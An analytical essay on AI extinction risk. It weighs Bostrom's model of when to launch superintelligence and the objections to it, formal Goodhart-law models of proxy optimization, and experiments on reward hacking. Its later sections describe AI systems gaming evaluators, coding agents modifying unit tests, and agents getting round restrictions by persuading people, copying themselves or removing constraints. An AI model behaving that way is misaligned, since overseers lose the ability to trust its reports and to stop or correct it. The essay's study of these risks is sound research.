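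In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks instead how long a planner should run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The planner accepts much more risk if the AI also reduces death rates. Bostrom's model resembles this last case, since the benefit in his model is mostly additional years of life.

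### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

The LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* contains most of the criticism that Bostrom has answered. One commenter took the now-or-never model to imply that a 97% risk of killing everyone is acceptable. To show how bad that would be, the commenter used a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under that reading, the model would make it acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but the commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should still prefer it to a 97% risk of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

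Bostrom replied that the model was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable, and that "it would risk being highly misleading to say that". The model shows only that, under the stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing people by lottery differently from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

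His reply is correct, but in making it he concedes the critic's main point. To conclude that launching is acceptable because it raises average life expectancy, we need the premise that whatever raises average life expectancy is acceptable. The example of killing 97% of people is a counterexample to that premise, and it would still be one if the figure were 19%, so the later models need a better premise as much as the first one does.

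### Leaving out future generations

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the evaluative choice itself. He compared it to asking what someone should do if they want to avoid death and don't mind killing other people. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also thought the choice settled the answer in advance and that the rest was "just fancy dress-up work". If only the present generation matters and only AI can make it immortal, then of course it should gamble on AI.

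That last charge is too strong, because the assumptions do not by themselves imply that a 50% risk justifies waiting nine years, or that very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch. But Habryka is right that the evaluative choice affects the result more than any other input, as the comparison with Binder's model suggests.

In reply, Bostrom wrote of the person-affecting view, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". He described it as one possible component of a more complicated ethical view, worth analysing separately. His earlier papers had worked out the impersonal perspective, which he thinks is even further from how governments make decisions. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

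The AI researcher Jan Kulveit raised a related objection based only on the wishes of people now alive, who want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. A calculation that adds up years of healthy life leaves these wishes out, so it does not fully represent even the people it counts. Bostrom replied that concern for one's children favours a later launch but concern for one's parents favours an earlier one. He agreed that people may want the world to continue, but left that for an analysis of existential risk that he had once planned to include and says he may never write.

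Even a little such concern would favor a much later and safer launch. The commenter who found the error in the table also calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best selfish plan is to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of 1,120 years. People who settled for 1,008 years could wait 11 years, which would cut the risk of extinction from about 19% to about 6%.

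In the main case, with a starting risk of 50%, waiting 20 years instead of 9.4 would cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%, but would reduce life expectancy from about 910 years to 813. Almost two fifths of the people now alive would die before the launch, instead of one fifth. Life expectancy changes slowly around its peak, so calling the date "optimal" exaggerates how much the exact date matters. Someone with even a mild interest in humanity's survival could reasonably wait twice as long.

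### Life extension without superintelligence

In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient's only alternative is death, but real patients may have other treatments. DaystarEld, a pseudonymous commenter on LessWrong, complained that Bostrom models the progress of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. If death rates halved, the break-even risk in the main case would fall from 19% to 10%, and the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 15.

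Bostrom writes that it might make sense to postpone the launch for 50 years if people became confident that the rate of ageing would fall by 90% within five years. He also considers a case in which death rates fall to the level he expects from superintelligence as soon as a capable system exists. The recommended pauses then get longer, though not dramatically at a discount rate of 3%. At 1.5%, some become much longer.

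DaystarEld is right that something is missing. Bostrom shows how the answer would change if a breakthrough in longevity research were coming, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is, and readers of his main tables have to assume that it isn't coming. Bostrom apologized for not having numbers and replied that progress in the field had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He considered this another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

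### From calculation to advice

Bostrom writes in his conclusion that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He explains that the models treat timing "as if there were a simple knob to turn", although nobody controls the date and any attempt to change it would have other effects. At the top of the LessWrong version, he advises readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers".

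Many readers have nevertheless taken the paper as advice. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. He had once written that he was very uneasy about the prospect of politicians treating an older argument of Bostrom's as "a guide to policy worth taking literally", and he thinks the worry applies even more strongly to the new paper. Kulveit predicted that people would quote the new paper selectively, using the surgery metaphor and the slogan to suggest that faster is better, and retreating to the narrow calculation when anyone objected. Bostrom called this plausible and added that he had no comparative advantage in staying "on message".

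People who quote the paper bear some of the responsibility. Its subtitle is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and the second sentence of its abstract states the person-affecting assumption. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) included that sentence when it shared the abstract. When Habryka complained that the central assumption should have been more prominent, Bostrom asked, "More up front than in the title?" Habryka answered that considerations for existing people are not the same as a person-affecting view, because existing people care about the future.

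But Bostrom also makes some unconditional claims. He states that the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence is surgery, not Russian roulette. This is a claim about the actual choice, and it is true only if the interests of people now alive are most of what matters. In ordinary surgery, the patient also consents, and nobody else dies if it fails. In the copy on his website, Bostrom writes that it "becomes clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the LessWrong copy he writes only that this "becomes plausible". His disclaimer about policy isn't in the abstract, and just after repeating it in the conclusion, he offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical implication.

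Bostrom's discussion of policy is also lopsided. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, such as by driving research underground or becoming a permanent ban. These are all worth considering, and he mentions a few possible benefits of such a campaign. But he gives no comparable list of ways in which hurrying could backfire, although he recommends hurrying in half of his slogan. For instance, a rush to build the first capable system could leave the leading developer with too small a lead for the pause at the end.

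Häggström's reading is therefore understandable, though it overlooks how much waiting the model recommends. A government that took the model literally and believed the risk was 50% and falling by a tenth each year would delay launch for more than nine years. It would also need to defend the premises that Bostrom declines to defend, above all that future generations count for nothing. Bostrom regarded this misuse of the calculation as plausible, and could have made it harder, though not impossible, by putting the disclaimer in the abstract and the "if" before the surgery analogy.

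## Which models could test the claim that extreme optimization ends in extinction

Bostrom's timing model assumes a risk of extinction, such as 50%. Deriving that risk would require a model of how an AI system's pursuit of a goal could kill everyone. Most attempts begin with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target."

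*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) describes a university department that maximizes its number of publications as a proxy for good research. At first the research improves. Later the staff publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse. Researchers call similar behavior in AI systems reward hacking. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent learned to score points by driving in circles.

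Optimizing a proxy doesn't always backfire, and when it does, the harm can fall far short of extinction, as in the boat race. Suppose an employer hires people by their test scores, and each score is true ability plus some error. If extreme ability is more common than extreme error, the top scorers are very able. But if extreme errors are more common, the top scorers mostly got lucky, and raising the pass mark eventually achieves nothing or even does harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes mathematical results of this kind. A model of extinction therefore has to explain both why the gap between the proxy and what people want would become large and why it would be deadly.

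### A robot with an incomplete list

The best-known formal model of the problem is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell 2021). In this model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that a human values, each with a lower bound. More of any attribute is better for her but uses up more of a limited stock of resources. She gives a robot a proxy utility function that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy as far as the resources allow.

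Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and resources limit the sum of their squares to 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers have the system maximize only revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

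| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound. If diversity were still above zero, the system could raise its score by lowering diversity a little and using the freed resources for revenue, so the process would not have settled.

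Their main theorem requires a condition called compactness, which means roughly that nobody can keep changing the world in one direction forever without either running out of resources or pushing true utility below any given level. If the condition holds, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, the human's utility ends up at or below that level, provided an omitted attribute's lower bound is low enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete proxy can rise as far as possible without utility falling that low.

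A two-attribute example from Neth shows why the lower bound matters. True utility is happiness plus beauty, *x* + *y*, and resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state within this limit has about 3.32 of each, for a true utility of 6.64. A robot that maximizes only happiness drives beauty to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, happiness and true utility both end at 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness rises only to 4.32 and true utility falls to −5.7. If it can fall to −100, true utility falls to −95.7. The robot will push beauty as far below 0 as it can, even though this adds less than 0.1 to happiness.

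Neth objects that the theorem doesn't establish that lower bounds are low. If the world starts with 2 of each attribute and beauty can't fall below 0, the robot raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, so the human is better off with the robot. He also points out that compactness excludes every utility function with a floor, although optimizing a proxy can surely go wrong even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

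He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, under which some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and any world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. If it holds, a robot with an incomplete proxy eventually makes things worse than they were. This condition is much easier to believe, but accepting it means assuming most of the conclusion. "Worse than today" also includes outcomes as mild as a dull news feed as well as the end of the world.

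### Missing the Moon

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what kind of model could test the claim that virtually any goal, pursued far enough, would lead to human extinction. They call this claim the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true.

The claim is weak because it concerns only what happens in the limit. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* contrasts it with a uniform version, which says that virtually any goal is deadly beyond a single level of optimization power. If the goal of making *n* paperclips becomes deadly only at power level *n*, then each of these goals is deadly at some level, but no single level makes nearly all of them deadly. One can accept both versions and still think that nobody will ever build a system that powerful.

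Kovarik and colleagues explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure it will land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss because it is pointing directly at the Moon, which will move away before the rocket arrives. They want to settle the disagreement with a model, but an accurate one might need differential calculus, which neither of them understands and perhaps nobody in their world has invented yet.

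They can manage with a much cruder model, as long as it represents the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the journey time, which are what Bob's argument is about. A drawing with a fixed Moon is useless for this purpose, however precise it is otherwise. Leaving out the Moon's diameter is a less obvious flaw, but without it Alice and Bob can't tell how far the Moon has to move before the rocket misses. The Moon travels about a kilometre a second and has a radius of about 1,700 kilometres, so a rocket aimed at its centre has less than half an hour to arrive, whereas the Apollo missions took about three days. This calculation ignores gravity and treats the Moon's path as a straight line, but it is good enough to evaluate Bob's argument.

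An inaccurate model can therefore be informative. This adds something useful to Williamson's defence of idealizations, because critics can ask whether a model leaves out something the argument depends on, which is a better complaint than that it is unrealistic. Even a good model of Bob's argument wouldn't settle whether the rocket lands, since the rocket might miss or hit for reasons he never mentioned.

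### Four steps to extinction

Kovarik and colleagues apply the same method to what they consider a representative argument that extreme optimization ends in extinction. For each step, they identify something a model must contain to be useful for evaluating that step.

| Step | Reason given | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| People's attempts to specify their values will be imperfect. | Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. | These concepts are not basic elements of the model. |
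| An imperfect goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment. | It can take almost anything apart for resources. | The agent can change or dismantle nearly everything. |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone. | People depend on their bodies and surroundings, and they might resist. | Some outcomes represent human extinction. |
| Restrictions fail against a powerful enough agent. | The real world offers many ways around them. | At least one such way exists. |

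They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a person to act for it, build a helper out of its own parts, rub out the chalk, or discover a trick its designers never thought of. A model therefore needs at least one of the following: other agents who respond flexibly, an agent that can copy itself, restrictions that are part of the environment, or features unknown to the designer.

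Many familiar test environments fail at least one of these requirements. In a game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm", the designer has already decided what counts as harm. A virtual conference hall may contain many objects, but nobody can break them. A player of Coast Runners can crash the boat, which might represent the captain's death but could hardly represent human extinction.

Kovarik and colleagues add two requirements that don't depend on the argument. The modeller must have at least tried to represent the phenomenon accurately. Chess as defined by its rules is an accurate model of the game that people play, but not of a war between medieval kingdoms. The model should also be formally solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find strategies for the given goals and prove that they are near-optimal. Some variants of poker qualify, but the real world does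 not. A model that meets every requirement except solvability can still be useful for experiments.

### What the attribute model leaves out

Kovarik and colleagues list Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model among related research but do not check it against these requirements. It clearly fails the one about human concepts, because community well-being is one of the four numbers that make up the state of the world. The designers can leave that number out of the proxy, but they can't define well-being wrongly, for example by counting pictures of smiling faces. The model therefore covers omissions from the proxy but not bad definitions, which the argument for extinction mainly relies on.

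It also fails the requirement about restrictions. The basic version has none to get around. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a version in which the human looks at the world at regular intervals and can switch the robot off or give it a new proxy. If she always picks the right attributes and the robot leaves the others alone, the world moves towards the best state that resources allow. She could perhaps count as another agent who responds flexibly. But the robot can't deceive her, copy itself or refuse a new proxy, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that their solution depends on the robot not hindering her.

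Nothing in the recommendation example represents extinction, but one could add an attribute for the number of people alive, with a lower bound of zero. If the proxy omitted this attribute, the proof about omitted attributes would become a proof of extinction.

That would be far too easy, because the proof assumes that more of any attribute always uses up resources. People would then only take up resources that the robot could use for something else. The assumption would be false even in the example being extended, since a recommendation system without users earns no advertising revenue. The extended model therefore assumes an answer to the important question of whether a powerful AI system would still need people, as customers or to run its power stations. The proof also applies only if the designers forgot to mention survival, which seems an unlikely mistake.

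The model does better on the other requirements. The robot can reduce any attribute to its minimum, which is a simple form of dismantling, and anyone who knows some calculus can find the best state. Although the model fails as a test of the extinction claim, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did not make that claim. They built the model to represent incomplete objectives, and it is a fair attempt at that.

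### Is the danger invisible?

Each requirement tends to make a model more complicated, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model meeting all of them would be too complicated to solve. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which would be dangerous if the claim were true. They conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to current scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

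They offer this as a possibility and do not prove that the requirements conflict. A small model can meet nearly all of the requirements. It could be built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A few stable patterns represent people, and a designer chooses a starting pattern for the agent in a five-by-five patch surrounded by a wall of cells. The goal is to have as many cells as possible on after 1,000 steps.

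Whether something is alive in this world depends on whether a pattern persists, so being alive is not a basic element. Patterns can destroy each other, so extinction is possible, and the wall is made of the same cells as everything else. A computer could try all of the about 34 million possible starting patterns, so the model is solvable. It therefore meets all four requirements in the table, but nobody would learn much about AI from it, because it isn't designed to be accurate.

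So the case for invisibility rests on the demand for accuracy, the vaguest requirement on the list. Kovarik and colleagues ask only for an attempt at accuracy, and their own rocket example shows how inaccurate a useful model can be. They have not shown that every model accurate enough to be convincing is too complicated to solve, though this may well be true.

The demand for solvability also seems too strict. Suppose a factory agent could make at most a million paperclips without harming anyone, and one lethal plan would make two million. Then the best plan is lethal, even if no one can work out what it is. To prove that extreme optimization is lethal, a modeller only needs to show that one lethal strategy exceeds an upper limit on what harmless strategies can achieve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof about omitted attributes works much like this. It rules out every final state in which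 any of an omitted attribute remains, without identifying the best state.

In other respects, the list may be too short. In the LessWrong discussion of *Extinction Risks from AI*, one commenter argued that a model also has to represent the strategic situation of an AI system that doesn't care about people. Such a system might spare humanity if it expected that another AI, met in the distant future, would reward it for doing so. The commenter thought a model without this is as useless for evaluating arguments about extinction as a model with a fixed Moon is for evaluating Bob's. For similar reasons, another commenter found literal extinction an odd thing to study, and suggested asking about outcomes in which AI probably kills more than a billion people. The reply was that the ideas don't depend on the outcome chosen. That is mostly right, because replacing extinction with a billion deaths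 would change only one of the requirements.

Kovarik hopes that the work will influence public debate. He writes in *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* that quite a few people are sceptical about AI risk because nobody can describe the threat rigorously. But if researchers would fail to find a convincing rigorous model whether or not the threat is real, their failure should neither lower nor raise anyone's estimate of the risk.

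### Testing one step at a time

Kovarik and colleagues mention a more hopeful possibility, dividing the question into parts that simpler models can handle. Different models already cover different steps. Turner's theorems concern an agent's incentives to keep its options open, and versions of the off-switch game concern one kind of restriction. Two papers from 2026 address the first step, the claim that people can't specify their values well enough.

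Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about human preferences a safe goal must contain. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold that lies between two baselines: the results of expertly pursuing an arbitrary goal, and those of acting without any knowledge at all. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world. Their theorem is

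information ≥ *D*/*p*

Here *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. *D* measures how far the threshold exceeds what an agent with an arbitrary goal would achieve. If the threshold is 0.5 and such an agent would achieve about 0.01, *D* is 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, a safe goal needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be vastly larger. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones could not be reached.

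The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns it would be terrible for everyone in Paris to die learns nothing about whether the same is true of London. Human values are not an arbitrary list, so this assumption resembles the mistake Guerzhoy found in the proof about learning human behaviour.

Marklund and colleagues recognize the problem and extend the theorem to clusters of equally good outcomes. They argue that *p* would still be tiny, but their argument depends on the assumption that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. If one cluster is as broad as "the power grid works and nobody gets hurt", a capable agent can almost certainly bring about at least one of its outcomes. With *p* at 0.5, the theorem requires less than five bits.

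Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, consider goals that include every relevant attribute but give some the wrong weight. Suppose the recommendation system's goal gives revenue and engagement ten times as much weight as the other two attributes, diversity and well-being. Diversity and well-being then end at 0.7 each, and true utility ends at 15.5, still below its starting level of 16. Cross and colleagues prove that some goal with the wrong weights leads to an outcome as bad as any on the efficient frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. In their restaurant example, an agent whose goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely.

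Cross and colleagues also prove that, in a world that varies continuously, no imperfect test can exclude every catastrophic goal. Suppose developers verify that an agent's values match human values to within 1% in 99.9% of cases. A goal can pass this test and still rank the worst possible state highest if it differs from human values only in a narrow spike around that state. They stress that they have shown only that such goals exist, and they admit that the spike is "not particularly natural". The proof doesn't show how often training would produce such a goal, which depends on how training works.

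Dividing the argument also creates a problem that can't be seen in any single model. Proofs of the separate steps establish the whole argument only if "imperfect" means the same thing in each. Cross and colleagues make it plausible that every goal will have slightly wrong weights, but in the recommendation example such errors leave some well-being intact. The step from disruption to extinction needs an error so large that the best world for the agent contains no people.

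### What experiments add

In all these models, the modeller decides what is wrong with the goal. Experiments can show which flaws training produces and what AI systems do with them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds that large models learn to look good to the person or system evaluating them, and rarely fail at their tasks completely. Early in training, higher scores go with better work. Later, strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and superficial features come to dominate the score.

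This mechanism differs from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The measure itself becomes unreliable in unfamiliar situations, even if the designers left nothing off their list. But the results can look the same. Neth notes that in 2023 Leo Gao and two colleagues observed a similar rise and fall when they optimized against a simplified model of a reward.

Marklund and colleagues cite recent reports of coding agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to improve their scores. A computer full of files meets more of Kovarik's requirements than the attribute model does. "Good code" is not one of its basic elements, and the agent can rewrite much of what it finds, including the tests meant to constrain it. The computer is also a real environment rather than a metaphor. Nobody can solve this environment formally, and it contains no outcome that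 represents extinction, but it can provide evidence about imperfect goals and weak restrictions together.

Experiments can also show whether gaming a test leads to anything worse. Researchers had found that models trained to write insecure code became misaligned in ways unrelated to coding. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes tests of whether the same happens to models that learn to cheat on programming tasks. All of these models scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment. But in one of them, a version of GPT-4o, a feature associated with a toxic persona was more active than in the original model. No theorem about proxies could have predicted either result. The 0% counts against the idea that any reward hacking makes a system generally hostile, though the internal change suggests that the measure may have missed something.

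Marklund and colleagues themselves describe most known reward hacking as benign. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, argues that more capable systems should be harder to align and could do more harm. His argument depends on the premise that present failures will get worse with capability, which experimenters can test only up to the capability of existing systems. They can't observe the limit that Extinction-level Goodhart's Law describes.

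Developers need to know how much optimization is too much, and the weak version of the law doesn't specify this. Marklund and colleagues prove that moderate optimization can improve on acting without knowledge even when the goal contains very little information about human preferences. An experimenter could vary how hard a system optimizes, have people carefully check the quality of its work, and record where quality peaks. Repeating this with more capable systems would show whether the peak occurs at weaker or stronger optimization, and how steeply quality falls beyond it.

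Neth similarly recommends, as a safeguard, stopping optimization as soon as things start to get worse. He acknowledges that this works only if people notice the downturn, which may be delayed or hard to measure, and the system lets them stop it. Reward hacking makes the downturn harder to notice, because a system that has learned to look good to its evaluators will still seem to be improving after its work has started to get worse.
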